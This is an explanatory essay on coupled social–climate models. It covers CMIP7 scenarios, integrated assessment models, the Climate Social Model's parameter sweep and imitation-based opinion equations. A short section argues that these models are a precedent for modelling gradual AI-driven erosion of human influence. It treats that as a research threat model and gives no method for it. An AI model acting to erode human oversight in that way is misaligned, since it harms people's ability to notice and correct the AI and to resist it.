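# Coupled social–climate models and what they teach about modelling AI-driven disempowerment

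## What a coupled social–climate model is

A coupled social–climate model is a computer model in which people's opinions or behaviour change greenhouse gas emissions, and the changing climate in turn changes people's opinions or behaviour. Researchers have published such models since about 2018. Most of them combine a simplified climate model, which calculates warming from emissions, with a model of how views, habits or support for a policy spread through a population. Different disciplines had developed these two parts separately.

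The word "coupled" comes from climate science. The first global climate models covered only the atmosphere. Modellers linked the atmosphere to an ocean in 1969 and added vegetation in the 1980s. In *The Earth has humans, so why don't our climate models?*, Beckage, Lacasse and colleagues (2020) use this history to argue that modellers should add people next, since people cause emissions and notice some of their effects.

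### How climate projections are usually made

In an ordinary climate projection, researchers first write an emissions scenario, a year-by-year path for emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2) and other pollutants up to 2100 or beyond. A climate model then uses that path to calculate temperatures, rainfall and other conditions. The calculated warming does not change the emissions path. Modellers call such emissions exogenous because researchers set them in advance, while quantities that the model calculates are endogenous.

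The newest scenarios are an example. Every six or seven years, climate modelling groups around the world run a common set of simulations, which feed into the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. For the current round, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven emissions paths. The "medium" path freezes climate policy at what governments had put into force by 2025. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran this path through a simple climate model and found that warming relative to the late nineteenth century passed 2 °C around 2050 and reached 2.9 °C in 2100. The scenario therefore assumes that no government adds a climate policy during 75 years of rising heat. Frozen policy suits the path's purpose, which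 is to provide a benchmark for comparing stronger or weaker policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues don't present it as the most likely future.

Two of the other paths change direction partway through the century. In the "medium-to-low" scenario, emissions follow the medium path until 2040 and then fall to net zero by 2100. In the accompanying storyline, this happens partly because political obstacles to action shrink as climate damage becomes more visible. The "high-to-low" scenario turns around later in the century, and its storyline also mentions policy that responds to observed damage. A reaction to warming is therefore part of the story, but the scenario's designers chose its date by hand, so a climate model that warms unusually fast gets the same turning point as one that warms slowly. The designers also ask for scenarios without any climate damage to farming, energy use or economic growth.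 Van Vuuren and colleagues therefore judge the scenarios plausible only on the assumption of no such damage.

In earlier rounds, modellers set the concentration of CO2 in the air in advance. Most runs in the current round start from emissions instead, and the climate model calculates how much CO2 the land and oceans take up as the world warms. This makes the carbon cycle's response to warming endogenous, but the models still don't calculate how voters respond to it.

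The spread of warming across emissions paths gives some idea of how much that omission might matter. Moore (2022), in *How to model society's response to climate change*, noted that warming in 2100 varies more between emissions paths than it does because of uncertainty about the climate system. This was clear in the previous scenarios, whose central estimates ran from 1.5 °C to 4.7 °C. The new ones run from 1.6 °C to 3.3 °C by Hausfather's calculation, a spread of 1.7 °C, which equals the range of physical uncertainty around the medium path alone (2.2 °C to 3.9 °C). The comparison is rough, because nobody has attached probabilities to the seven paths, but it suggests that what societies do is now about as large a source of uncertainty about warming in 2100 as the physics, rather than a much larger one.

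### What integrated assessment models add

The emissions paths come from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy use and climate to compare climate policies. Carbon Brief's *How ‘integrated assessment models’ are used to study climate change* (2018) divides them into simple models, small enough to run in a spreadsheet, and complex ones with separate modules for the economy, energy, land and climate.

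DICE, the best-known simple model, already contains a feedback loop. Emissions cause warming, warming reduces economic output, and the loss of output is a reason to cut emissions. But a single imaginary decision-maker chooses the cuts for the entire world, knowing the future perfectly and picking the path with the highest welfare. This is a reasonable way to ask what society should do about climate change but, as Beckage, Moore and Lacasse (2022) point out in their review of the field, *Incorporating human behaviour into Earth system modelling*, a poor way to ask what it will do. Most coupled social–climate models try to answer the second question.

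The complex models include much more detail about how people use energy. In IMAGE, a Dutch model, population and income determine how much heating, transport and other services people want, and relative costs then determine which fuels and technologies supply them. Some models of this type search for the cheapest way to meet a target over the whole century, while others step forward a few years at a time under preset rules. *Integrated assessment models*, a reference page from the modellers' consortium, IAMC, calls the first approach optimisation and the second simulation. In both, the modules affect one another. If demand for energy rises, fuel becomes more expensive, and the higher price then holds demand down.

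Policy is usually an input. A researcher specifies a carbon price of, say, $100 per tonne, or a limit on warming, and the model returns an energy system to match. The IPCC, in a passage that Carbon Brief quotes, lists the "mitigation policy environment" among the input assumptions, next to population growth. When Carbon Brief surveyed the complex models in 2018, almost all research with them left out economic damage from climate change, so in most of that work warming had no effect on the economy or the electorate.

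Public attitudes do enter the models through the shared storylines behind many scenarios, which rate the "social acceptance" of each energy technology. Modellers usually translate this rating into a surcharge on the cost of unpopular technologies or a discount on popular ones. That may be good enough for working out which power stations get built, but it can't represent public attitudes changing in response to events during the model run.

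Some of the people who build these models see this as a weakness. In *Climate policy models need to get real about people*, Peng, Iyer and colleagues (2021), a group of integrated assessment modellers and political economists, called politics the missing factor. Their example is France in 2018, where a planned rise in fuel tax helped set off large protests and the government dropped the increase. A model with the tax as a fixed input would still have counted the emissions savings. The group listed public opinion and confidence in political institutions among eight things that modellers could feasibly add.

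### The basic loop

A coupled social–climate model adds them by closing a circle: temperature, perception, opinion, policy or behaviour, emissions, and temperature again.

When the world warms a little, people experience the change through local weather, not the global average. Local weather mixes the long-term trend with a lot of chance, and people interpret it in light of what they already believe. Someone who already worries about climate change will tend to take a heatwave as confirmation and discount a cold spell, a habit psychologists call biased assimilation. Most people also compare this summer with the last few summers, not with those of a century ago. This shifting baseline can hide a slow change almost completely.

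People's perceptions then affect what they think should happen, as do the opinions of friends, neighbours and public figures. These views can change emissions directly, if people drive less or insulate their homes, or through policy, if they support governments that tax carbon and subsidise clean energy. Lower emissions affect temperature slowly, because warming depends mainly on the total CO2 emitted over time. A cut this year slows the rise but doesn't reverse it. The cycle repeats with the next year's weather.

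The 2022 review by Beckage and colleagues groups the human half of this circle into cognition (how people process what they experience), contagion (how beliefs and behaviour spread) and response (what people or governments then do). Not every model includes all three. Some leave out cognition by assuming that everyone knows the exact global temperature. Each link is an empirical claim, and any of them could turn out to be weak. If hot summers barely change opinion, or opinion barely changes policy, the circle has little effect.

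A coupled model can also be very small. In *Determinants of successful mitigation in coupled social-climate dynamics* (2023), the social half consists only of the percentage of people who take action against climate change. This percentage responds to warming over the previous ten years. The physical half models forest dieback, with forest growth depending on that percentage.

### Coupling, interface variables and feedback

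Two models have a two-way coupling when each changes the other as they run. Similarly, when a navigation app sends drivers down an empty road, the road fills up and the app changes its advice. In a one-way coupling, the first model feeds into the second but isn't affected by it.

One-way coupling is easier and often useful. *The power of bridging decision scales* (Filatova, Akkerman and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an integrated assessment model supplies long-term paths for the energy transition, including carbon prices, to a simulation of households, firms and banks. The simulation then calculates unemployment, inflation and public debt along each path, which are results that central banks want. These results don't feed back into the integrated assessment model, so the carbon price would keep rising on schedule even if it put a tenth of the workforce out of work. Modellers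 would have to add that feedback to find out whether a society would tolerate such a price.

An interface variable is anything that one model passes to another. In social–climate models, the climate part usually passes only global average temperature to the social part, which passes back only annual emissions. Beckage and colleagues consider average temperature too coarse, since floods, droughts and storms probably shape people's views more. Some modellers therefore use a formula to convert average temperature into a number of extreme events. People in the model cannot react to anything that the interface leaves out, so it seems right to treat the coupling as a component in its own right, alongside the social and climate parts, as *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) does.

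When the coupling runs both ways, it creates a feedback, which can be balancing or reinforcing. A balancing feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one. A reinforcing feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and a faint hum becomes a shriek.

If people respond as expected, the main social–climate loop should be balancing, because more warming raises concern, which lowers emissions and limits further warming. There are also reinforcing loops, which can lower or raise emissions. Peng and colleagues describe how subsidies for wind and solar power lowered costs and created industries, which in turn encouraged more investment in renewables. But hotter summers lead people to cool their buildings more, which can raise emissions and make later summers hotter still.

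The relative strength of the two kinds of loop affects how uncertain a projection is. Beckage and colleagues think that including human behaviour may narrow the range of possible warming rather than widen it, because severe warming would provoke strong action and mild warming would lead to complacency, making both extremes less likely. This is a good argument where the balancing loop dominates, but where social norms reinforce themselves, a small early difference could lead two otherwise identical societies to very different levels of emissions. We can't tell from a diagram of the loops alone which of these will happen. We would also need to estimate the strength of each link, and there is little data for doing so.

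### Opinion dynamics

The contagion part of these models comes from opinion dynamics, the study of how views change as people influence one another. One approach tracks every person. For example, each simulated person might have a number from 0 (firmly against a carbon tax) to 1 (firmly for it) and move a quarter of the way toward whomever they meet, so a pair at 0.2 and 0.6 would move to 0.3 and 0.5. Much depends on who meets whom. People tend to associate with others like themselves, which researchers call homophily, and even a slight tendency of this sort can divide a population into groups that exchange little information. A simpler approach tracks only the share of people holding each view, with an equation for how that share changes. It runs almost instantly and is much easier to analyse, but it doesn't show who persuaded whom. Tracking individuals takes far more computing and local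 data, which is why, according to Filatova and colleagues, realistic versions rarely cover more than a city, a region or a country. Modellers also have to turn a verbal theory of behaviour into exact rules, and Beckage and colleagues warn in their 2022 review that small differences at this step often produce large differences in the results.

### Why the precedent matters for AI

Some researchers argue that AI could gradually erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state together, as it takes over work and decisions that now depend on people. Modelling this would require joining an opinion module (which tracks views, norms or support for a policy) to a macro model (a large-scale model of the economy). Job losses might change what voters want, for example, and what voters want might change how fast firms are allowed to automate. If either half is a scenario fixed in advance,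 the model cannot show whether people would notice their loss of influence in time and push back, which is much of what is in dispute. Climate researchers have already tried to join a changing physical system to a public that may or may not react. In 2025, Filatova and colleagues still counted opinion dynamics, lobbying and political processes among the open challenges for climate policy models. But climate researchers have had to decide which variables pass between the two halves, how strongly people respond and what data could settle these questions, and anyone modelling the AI case will face the same decisions.

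## A parameter sweep: a psychological model joined to a climate simulator

In January 2018 a working group of about a dozen researchers, including biologists, psychologists, geographers and mathematicians, published one of the first models in which human behaviour and global temperature affect each other. Brian Beckage of the University of Vermont led the work. The group's Climate Social Model joins a psychological theory of behaviour to C-ROADS, a climate simulator that runs on a laptop. NIMBioS's *Curbing Climate Change* (2018), the announcement by one of the two American research institutes that hosted the group, reports that the model projects warming of between 3.4 °C and 6.2 °C by 2100, depending on how people respond. The climate simulator alone projects 4.9 °C.

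There is little worldwide data on most of the quantities in the social half of the model, so the group ran the model 766,656 times with a different combination of settings each time, instead of trying to work out which response is most likely. Modellers call this a parameter sweep. It is a good way to find out which settings matter. But as Beckage and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 review, it describes how a system could behave and can't be used to work out which outcomes are probable.

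### From heat to memory

For each year of a run, the model uses the global average temperature to calculate an expected number of extreme temperature events, which rises linearly with warming. It then draws the actual number at random from a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts of independent events. If the expected number is four, most years have between two and six events, and about one year in fifty has nine or more.

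People in the model notice only the excess over what they have become used to, which is the number of events this year minus the average of recent years. The excess goes into a store that the group called memory, and a fixed fraction of the store drains away each year:

memory next year = memory this year + (events this year − recent average) − (memory this year ÷ time to forget)

Suppose recent years averaged four events and this year brings seven. The three extra events are added to memory. With a "time to forget" of ten years, a tenth of what remains disappears each year, so about one of the three is left after a decade.

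Because of this arithmetic, people in the model react to the speed of warming rather than the amount, which is a strong form of the shifting baseline. If the world warms at a steady pace, the number of events stays a constant distance above its recent average, and memory settles at the same level whether the world has warmed by 1 °C or 4 °C. If warming stopped, memory would fall toward zero, however hot the world had become.

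### From memory to emissions

The next steps come from the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In this theory, people's actions depend on their intentions, which depend on three things: their attitude to the action, the perceived social norm (how common or widely approved they think it is) and their perceived behavioural control (how easy they think it would be). A homeowner might like the idea of insulating the loft and know that the neighbours have done it, but still not act because they think they can't afford it.

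In the Climate Social Model, remembered events determine how risky people think climate change is. Perceived risk and people's belief that their own choices make a difference produce an attitude toward cutting emissions. The model combines this attitude with the norm, and perceived control then limits how much behaviour changes. The norm and perceived control are numbers between 0 and 1. A norm above about 0.5 favours lower emissions, and one well below 0.5 favours higher emissions. High perceived control strengthens the response in either direction.

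The theory doesn't specify how sharply people react as extreme events pile up, so the group tried three functional forms. On the logistic curve, the first few extra events cause a large reaction and later ones add little. On the cubic curve, people barely react at first and then react strongly. The linear form lies between the two. Each run uses one form throughout the social half of the model, so changing the form affects both how memory becomes perceived risk and how attitude, norm and control combine.

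The group also had to decide whether a change in behaviour lasts. Turning down a thermostat or driving less is easy to reverse, while insulation, a hybrid car or a new regulation keeps lowering emissions for years. In half the runs, the model applies each year's change only to that year, and in the other half it adds the change to all the earlier ones. If people were concerned enough to cut emissions by 1% every year, then after 30 years emissions would be 1% lower in the first case and about 30% lower in the second. Increases in emissions also accumulate in the second case.

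In every run of the main sweep, emissions can't change by more than 5% from one year to the next, a limit that represents how slowly buildings, vehicles and power stations are replaced. Emissions also can't fall below 20 billion tonnes (20 Gt) of CO2 a year, the amount the group assumed today's society needs. That was more than half of the world's fossil fuel emissions at the time.

### The climate simulator

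C-ROADS then calculates a new temperature from the new emissions, and the next year begins. Climate Interactive, which maintains the simulator, says in its *C-ROADS Technical Reference* that C-ROADS is meant to show climate negotiators and other decision-makers quickly what a set of national commitments would add up to. Users normally enter emissions for countries or groups of countries up to 2100, and C-ROADS calculates greenhouse gas concentrations, temperature, sea level and ocean acidity. In the Climate Social Model, the social half adjusts the emissions, which is part of what users normally do.

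The simulator leaves out almost all geography, which made it fast enough for hundreds of thousands of runs. Climate Interactive says the current version represents heat stored in land, surface ocean and deep ocean, and calculates how fast heat moves between the two ocean layers and escapes to space. It doesn't simulate the heatwaves people would notice, so the coupled model needs the formula for extreme events.

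Climate Interactive describes C-ROADS as "not intended as a tool for prediction or projections". The 4.9 °C baseline depends on assumptions about population, growth and energy that have since changed, and Climate Interactive's *C-ROADS User Guide* records a baseline of 3.6 °C from December 2020 and 3.3 °C from June 2023. The differences between the group's runs are therefore more useful than the temperatures themselves.

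### What the runs found

The ranges vary a lot with the assumptions behind them:

| Runs | Warming by 2100 | Width of range |
|---|---|---|
| C-ROADS without the social half | 4.9 °C | none |
| All runs with the social half | 3.4–6.2 °C | 2.8 °C |
| Logistic response | 3.4–6.2 °C | 2.8 °C |
| Linear response | 3.4–5.9 °C | 2.5 °C |
| Cubic response | 3.6–5.2 °C | 1.6 °C |
| Reversible changes, any response | 4.8–5.0 °C | 0.2 °C |

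The persistence of behavioural changes matters most. When the changes are reversible, the social half of the model barely affects the climate, whatever the norm, the level of control or the shape of the response. This makes sense because, given how memory works, steady warming produces a steady level of concern, which produces a small, constant reduction in emissions. Emissions move far from the baseline only when these reductions add up.

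Among the runs with lasting changes, the norm and perceived control together determine whether warming ends up above or below the baseline. The coolest group of runs, averaging 3.8 °C, combined the logistic curve with a norm of at least 0.55 and control of at least 0.45. The hottest group, averaging 5.7 °C, had the same curve and the same high control but a norm below 0.35. A strong norm has little effect when people feel unable to act. As control falls toward zero, warming returns to about 4.9 °C even when nearly everyone approves of cutting emissions. A norm slightly below 0.5 could still lead to less warming than the baseline, probably because rising concern outweighed it.

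Some of the more psychological details had little effect on most runs: how quickly people get used to extreme events, how fast they forget them and how much difference they think they can make. In the hottest runs, though, people did tend to forget quickly.

Louis Gross, a member of the group and then director of NIMBioS, told the institute that the key result was "some rational basis for hope". The sweep supports a modest version of this claim, because it shows that a plausible chain of reactions could lower warming by more than a degree. But the average over all the runs was 4.9 °C, the same as without a social response, and the hottest runs exceeded the baseline by almost as much as the coolest fell below it. That average depends on which settings the group included, so it isn't evidence that people's reactions will cancel out.

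A similar problem affects the group's policy suggestion that scientists quickly establish which extreme events climate change has made more likely. The aim was to move the public toward the logistic curve, where people react early, but in the sweep that curve produced both the coolest and the hottest runs. A faster reaction helps if norms favour cutting emissions and people feel able to do so. The group's other main suggestion, to concentrate on changes that are hard to reverse, has better support but needs the same condition, because increases in emissions can become permanent too.

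### Is behaviour as uncertain as physics?

The study's best-known claim is that uncertainty about behaviour is similar in size to uncertainty about the physical climate. Varying the social settings gave a range of 2.8 °C. With C-ROADS alone, the group got a range of 3.5 °C (2.9 °C to 6.4 °C) by varying climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 in the air, between 1.5 °C and 4.5 °C. The group concluded from this comparison that researchers should put similar effort into measuring both kinds of uncertainty.

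These two ranges measure different things. The limits of 1.5 °C and 4.5 °C came from the IPCC, which called that range "likely", a term it uses for at least a two-in-three chance. The most extreme physical possibilities therefore fall outside it. The social sweep varied the norm and perceived control across their entire scales, including combinations that may never occur. It also varied several social quantities, the shape of the response and the persistence of changes, while the physical comparison varied a single number. Neither exercise gives a probability for any temperature in its range. We know roughly how likely the true climate sensitivity is to lie between the IPCC's limits, but we have no similar estimate for the social ranges.

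The group's structural assumptions also determine how close the social range is to the physical range. When the group removed the 20 Gt floor, the coolest result fell by another 0.6 °C, to 2.8 °C. That would widen the social range to 3.4 °C, almost exactly the same as the physical range. With the cubic curve alone, the social range is less than half the physical range, and with reversible changes it is about 6% of it. The social range could therefore be almost anything from a negligible fraction of the physical range to equal to it, depending on choices for which the group had little data.

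The emissions floor affects the most hopeful results. The coolest runs reached it, and the 5% limit determined how soon, since emissions falling by 5% a year take about 14 years to halve. After that, greater worry among the people in these runs could not reduce emissions any further. The 3.4 °C at the bottom of the headline range therefore reflects an assumption about infrastructure at least as much as it reflects psychology. The floor also prevented any run in the main sweep from reaching net zero emissions. The group acknowledged this and called for better evidence on both limits.

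The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* (2021) give a best estimate of 3 °C for climate sensitivity, with a narrower range than before, so a repeat of the comparison would start with less uncertainty about the physical climate.

Even so, the claim has lasted. In their 2020 essay, Beckage and colleagues wrote that social uncertainty is "potentially as large" as physical uncertainty, which is fair. In *Implications of regional variations in climate change vulnerability and mitigation behaviour*, Punnavajhala, Lenton and colleagues (2025) drop the "potentially" and write that early models found the two to be comparable in magnitude. It seems safer to say that lasting changes in behaviour could move warming in 2100 by a degree or more in either direction. That is enough to justify measuring behaviour carefully, whether or not the social and physical ranges match.

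Treating the two uncertainties as separate may be a mistake. In some of the group's runs, a climate with a sensitivity of 6 °C warmed only as much as one with a sensitivity of 3.3 °C would have, because people reacted to the faster warming by cutting emissions more. With this balancing feedback, the effect of a physical unknown depends on the social settings. The warming was offset like this only with some of those settings, so we can't infer from the sweep whether real societies would limit warming in the same way.

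### A norm that never changes

Bury, Bauch and Anand (2019), in *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model*, object to how the Climate Social Model represents social influence. The modeller sets the norm at the start, and it stays fixed whatever the population does. People in the model don't learn from each other, so the pace at which they change depends on the weather, not on how many others have already changed.

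This objection applies most strongly to the hottest runs, in which the norm favours high emissions for the whole century even as the temperature rises by more than 5 °C and extreme events become more frequent. The coolest runs have the opposite problem, because they start with a norm that favours low emissions and the model doesn't explain how it arose. In both cases, the initial settings determine much of the outcome. The model makes emissions endogenous but leaves the norm, one of their most important causes, exogenous.

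Fixing the norm was a reasonable simplification for a first attempt, because it lets a reader see what a given norm would do if it lasted, without having to separate the norm's effects from its causes. But a fixed norm can't be used to answer questions about timing, such as whether a society that starts with an unfavourable norm would abandon it soon enough. Bury and colleagues instead make the norm depend on the share of people who are already cutting emissions.

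### One theory and several ways to code it

The group acknowledges that its results depend heavily on its choice of theory. Beckage and colleagues point out in the 2020 essay that the results come from one version of one behavioural theory, joined to a climate model without any geography, and that the model treats everyone on Earth as one homogeneous group. In the model, people who emit a lot and suffer little therefore react the same way as people who emit little and suffer a lot. They recommend building many social models with different theories and comparing them on the same tasks, as climate modellers do with physical models. They expect the social models to disagree more than the climate models do.

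In a 2022 review, Beckage and colleagues cite a count of 86 theories of human behaviour across the social sciences, few of which anyone has turned into equations.

Modellers can still code a single theory in different ways. In *One Theory*, Muelder and Filatova (2018) coded the theory of planned behaviour in three ways, two of them adapted from other researchers' models, and used each to simulate 5,800 homeowners in the Dutch municipality of Dalfsen deciding whether to buy solar panels. All three versions used the same local data and the same considerations: payback time, environmental benefit, comfort and what the neighbours had done. They differed mainly in where they included perceived control and how a household reached its decision.

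In the first version, a household had to pass a partly random affordability test and then chose the option it preferred. After 15 simulated years, 91% of homeowners had panels. The second version replaced the test by making affordability one of the factors that households weighed, and the share fell to 75%. In the third, the affordability test depended on the payback time, and the appeal of the panels then had to exceed a fixed threshold, which gave 58%.

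The versions also had different policy implications. When Muelder and Filatova let some households misjudge the payback time, adoption hardly changed in the first version and rose by about three percentage points in the second. In the third it rose from 58% to 98%, because the errors let many more households pass the affordability test. A council relying on the third version would conclude that accurate information discourages people from adopting solar panels, rather than that it makes little difference, as the other two versions suggest.

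Part of the trouble is that psychologists developed the theory to explain people's choices, not how those choices change over time. *Formalizing the Theory of Planned Behavior in Agent-Based Models, Literature review* (2024) describes it as a statistical model that modellers have to turn into a dynamic one, and finds that they do this in diverse ways. The Climate Social Model uses one of these dynamic versions. Its 766,656 runs vary the numbers and curves within that version but don't try any others, so the uncertainty about behaviour could be larger than the sweep suggests.

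### Switching parts off and changing shapes

Running the same climate simulator with and without the social model is the simplest and most useful feature of the study's design. Comparing the runs shows that reversible changes shift the projected temperature by about 0.1 °C and lasting ones by up to 1.5 °C. Without the climate-only run, which projected 4.9 °C, readers could not tell how much of a projected temperature came from psychology and how much from assumptions about growth and energy.

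Adding the social model introduces a fixed norm, which can raise or lower emissions by itself, and also lets people react to warming. A third set of runs could separate these effects by keeping the norm but freezing the number of extreme events at its 2010 level. The difference between those runs and the full model would measure the feedback alone. In the hottest runs, the norm may have caused most of the added warming, and people's reaction to heat may, if anything, have limited it.

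The sweep also shows why modellers should vary the shape of a response as well as its strength. A team that had tried only the cubic curve, with the same norms and levels of control, would have reported a range of 1.6 °C instead of 2.8 °C and might have concluded that behaviour is secondary. Whether effects accumulate is a similar modelling choice. It would arise in a model of how the public reacts to automation, where a protest may fade within months but a labour law can last for decades.

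When a model contains several such choices, it helps to calculate how much each contributes to the spread of results. The group did this with a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the runs into two sets whose average temperatures differ as much as possible. The tree split first on the norm and then on persistence, ahead of the shape of the curve. *Assessing the impacts of endogenous behavioural change on food demand*, a study with a newer model called FRIDA, instead uses variance-based sensitivity analysis to find which behavioural settings most affect people's diets. This method assigns each setting a share of the total variation in the results. Researchers can use either method to decide what to measure first, but the ranking holds only for the ranges and curves included in the analysis.

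## Small equation models in which opinion spreads by imitation

Bury and colleagues replaced the fixed norm of the Climate Social Model with one that shifts as people change their behaviour. The social half of their model is a single equation that readers can largely analyse by hand, and several later groups have extended it. Bury and colleagues built the model to study how social and climate processes interact, and they acknowledge that its simplicity limits its use for prediction.

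### The imitation rule

Everyone in the model is either a mitigator, who acts against climate change, or a non-mitigator. The share of mitigators is x. People compare themselves with randomly chosen others at a rate κ (kappa), the social learning rate. If the other person behaves differently and is better off, the observer switches with a probability proportional to how much better off the other person is.

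Bury and colleagues define how well off each kind of person is as follows:

- mitigator's payoff = −(cost of mitigating) + (gain from acting as the world warms) + δx
- non-mitigator's payoff = −(cost of not mitigating) − (loss from not acting as the world warms) + δ(1 − x)

The cost of mitigating might be the price of solar panels, and the cost of not mitigating might be a carbon tax. The last term in each line represents the social norm. People benefit from doing what others do, and δ (delta) sets the size of that benefit.

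Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives the gain from switching to mitigation, −β + f(T) + δ(2x − 1). β (beta) is the net cost of mitigating, and f(T) combines the two warming terms, which grow with temperature T. The norm term, δ(2x − 1), is negative when mitigators are a minority and positive when they are a majority.

Each non-mitigator meets mitigators at a rate of κx, and non-mitigators make up 1 − x of the population. Multiplying these by the gain from switching gives the yearly change in the share of mitigators:

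dx/dt = κx(1 − x)[−β + f(T) + δ(2x − 1)]

If the part in square brackets is negative, mitigators switch back and x falls. The equation is a replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, in which behaviours with higher payoffs spread through a population. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly everyone behaves the same way, because people then rarely meet anyone who behaves differently. If x is zero, it stays at zero however hot the world gets, because people in the model can start mitigating only by copying someone who already does.

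### How warming enters the equation

Bury and colleagues gave f an S-shape:

f(T) = f_max ÷ (1 + e^(−ω(T − T_c)))

The incentive is small at low temperatures, rises fastest around a critical temperature T_c with steepness ω, and levels off at f_max. This shape was chosen partly because emissions had barely responded to the warming of the previous decade.

People in the model respond to the temperature they expect in the future, which they predict by extending the last ten years' trend in a straight line. Suppose the world has warmed by 1.2 °C, including 0.25 °C in the last decade. Someone who looks 20 years ahead adds 0.5 °C and reacts as if warming were already 1.7 °C.

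The warming terms also remove a familiar obstacle to climate action. A heatwave harms people who have cut their emissions as much as people who haven't, so everyone has a reason to leave the effort to others. If both groups in the model bore the same cost of warming, that cost would cancel out in the subtraction and warming would have no effect on behaviour. Bury and colleagues instead assume that warming makes mitigation more rewarding for the person who does it. *Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models* (Wisniewski, Zdyrski and Fu, 2026) uses the same kind of term and justifies it by the psychological cost of doing nothing and by personal benefits such as better health. Those effects may be real, but nobody has shown that they grow with global temperature along this curve.

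The climate half is a simple model of carbon moving between air, oceans, plants and soil. Emissions equal a baseline path multiplied by 1 − x, where x is the share of people who are mitigators, so a mitigator emits nothing. The model runs on historical emissions from 1800 to 2014, and then the social equation starts with 5% of people as mitigators.

### Why norms delay change

Mitigation spreads only when the part in square brackets is positive, that is, when f exceeds β + δ(1 − 2x). If β and δ are both 1 and 5% of people mitigate, the threshold is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, compared with 1 without norms (δ = 0). Norms therefore nearly double the concern about warming needed for this small minority to grow.

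The table shows how this changes as mitigation spreads. The values in the last two columns come from the equation with κ = 0.05 per year and f = 3, a level of concern well above the threshold.

| Share mitigating | f needed, with norms | f needed, without norms | Yearly change, with norms | Yearly change, without norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
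| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 95% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |

The length of the delay depends on the curve for f. *Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) later used a maximum of 5, a steepness of 3 and a critical temperature of 1.5 °C, with people reacting to the current temperature. On that curve, f reaches 1 at about 1.04 °C of warming and 1.9 at about 1.34 °C. At 0.2 °C of warming per decade, norms postpone the start by about 15 years.

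In the runs by Bury and colleagues, stronger norms held mitigation back for decades but hardly sped it up once mitigators were the majority, because by then the world was so warm that f outweighed the norm term. The curve for strong norms ran parallel to the curve for weak norms, years behind it.

This result depends on starting with 5% mitigators. If 76% of people were already mitigating, the same equation would give a threshold of 0.48, and norms would help from the first day.

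### Learning speed, cost and foresight

Bury and colleagues ran the model 100 times for each setting they compared, drawing the other parameters at random. With very rapid social learning, warming peaked at 2.2 °C. When learning took about a generation, which they considered more realistic, it peaked at 3.5 °C. If the share of mitigators never changed, temperature kept rising for at least two centuries.

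Cutting the net cost of mitigation by 67% raised the share of mitigators in 2060 from 10% to 90%. The effect is so large because a lower cost lets mitigation start spreading earlier, and each new mitigator then gives others someone to copy.

Foresight mattered about as much as learning speed. Peak warming fell by 0.6 °C when people looked ten years further ahead than in the standard settings, and rose by 1 °C when they looked ten years less far ahead. Temperature responds to emissions with a delay of decades, so people who wait until they feel the warming act too late to avoid much of it.

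Based on these runs, Bury and colleagues recommended speeding up social learning first, for example through media coverage and public forums, and then lowering the cost of mitigation. Faster learning helped a lot when learning was slow but brought diminishing returns, while cost reductions lowered the peak more steadily. Keeping warming within their target required both.

The advice to both speed up social learning and lower the cost of mitigation seems better founded than the advice about which to do first. The paper chose the order by plotting peak warming against learning speed and cost, then following the steepest downward path. But the steepest direction depends on how the axes are scaled, and there is no natural way to compare a faster rate of imitation with a cheaper solar panel. Choosing an order would require knowing how much money or political effort each step takes, which the model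 doesn't include. It is also unclear whether more media coverage would raise the learning speed κ in the way the paper assumes.

### Which numbers were guesses

The climate parameters came from an existing model whose author had fitted them to historical trends. Bury and colleagues describe the social parameters as speculative and gave them wide ranges: 0.02 to 0.2 per year for the learning rate, 0.5 to 1.5 for both the net cost and the strength of norms, and 4 to 6 for the maximum of f. They based the cost of warming relative to the cost of mitigation on the argument in the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report, that preventing climate change costs far less than suffering it. In the abstract, they call the range of learning rates "empirically plausible", which seems inconsistent with calling the social parameters speculative.

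When Bury and colleagues set every social parameter to its least favourable limit, mitigation didn't spread during the period they studied, and warming followed the highest of the IPCC's scenarios. When they set every one to its most favourable limit, warming stayed below 2 °C. The width of this range was partly a design requirement, because they had set out to build a model that could reproduce scenarios from below 2 °C to 4 °C of warming by 2100. We can't use the model to tell whether real differences in social learning change warming by a degree or by a tenth of one.

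This kind of model is more useful for finding effects in an unexpected direction. A dimmer sun always reduces warming in the climate model alone, but in the coupled model it could raise peak warming. Slower warming gave people less reason to mitigate, and the extra emissions more than offset the weaker sunlight. The size of that effect is not reliable, but the mechanism is plausible, and a climate model with fixed emissions could not have produced it.

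### Rich and poor

The original equation treats everyone as alike. *When conflicts get heated, so does the planet* (Menard, Bury, Bauch and Anand, 2021) divides the population into a rich and a poor group, each with its own share of mitigators. It adds a homophily setting between 0 and 1. At 0, people imitate both groups equally and feel the norms of both, while at 1 they ignore the other group completely.

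The poor group's cost of mitigating rises when fewer of the rich mitigate or when the income gap widens, which represents dissatisfaction at making sacrifices that the rich won't. The University of Guelph's announcement of the study, *When Group Conflicts Heat Up, So Does Earth* (2021), identifies this dissatisfaction and homophily as the two processes that drove the groups apart and made action less likely. According to Wisniewski and colleagues, more homophily raised peak warming in that model whatever the starting conditions.

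Wisniewski and colleagues combined almost the same social equations with a model of forest dieback and found that homophily could either increase or reduce the amount of forest left after 200 years. In one set of runs, people saw warming as costly and the poor had little resentment, so nearly all of the poor mitigated. Without homophily, the rich followed their example, and forest covered about 80% of the area under a wide range of conditions. With complete homophily, the rich did not follow, and forest usually covered about 50%.

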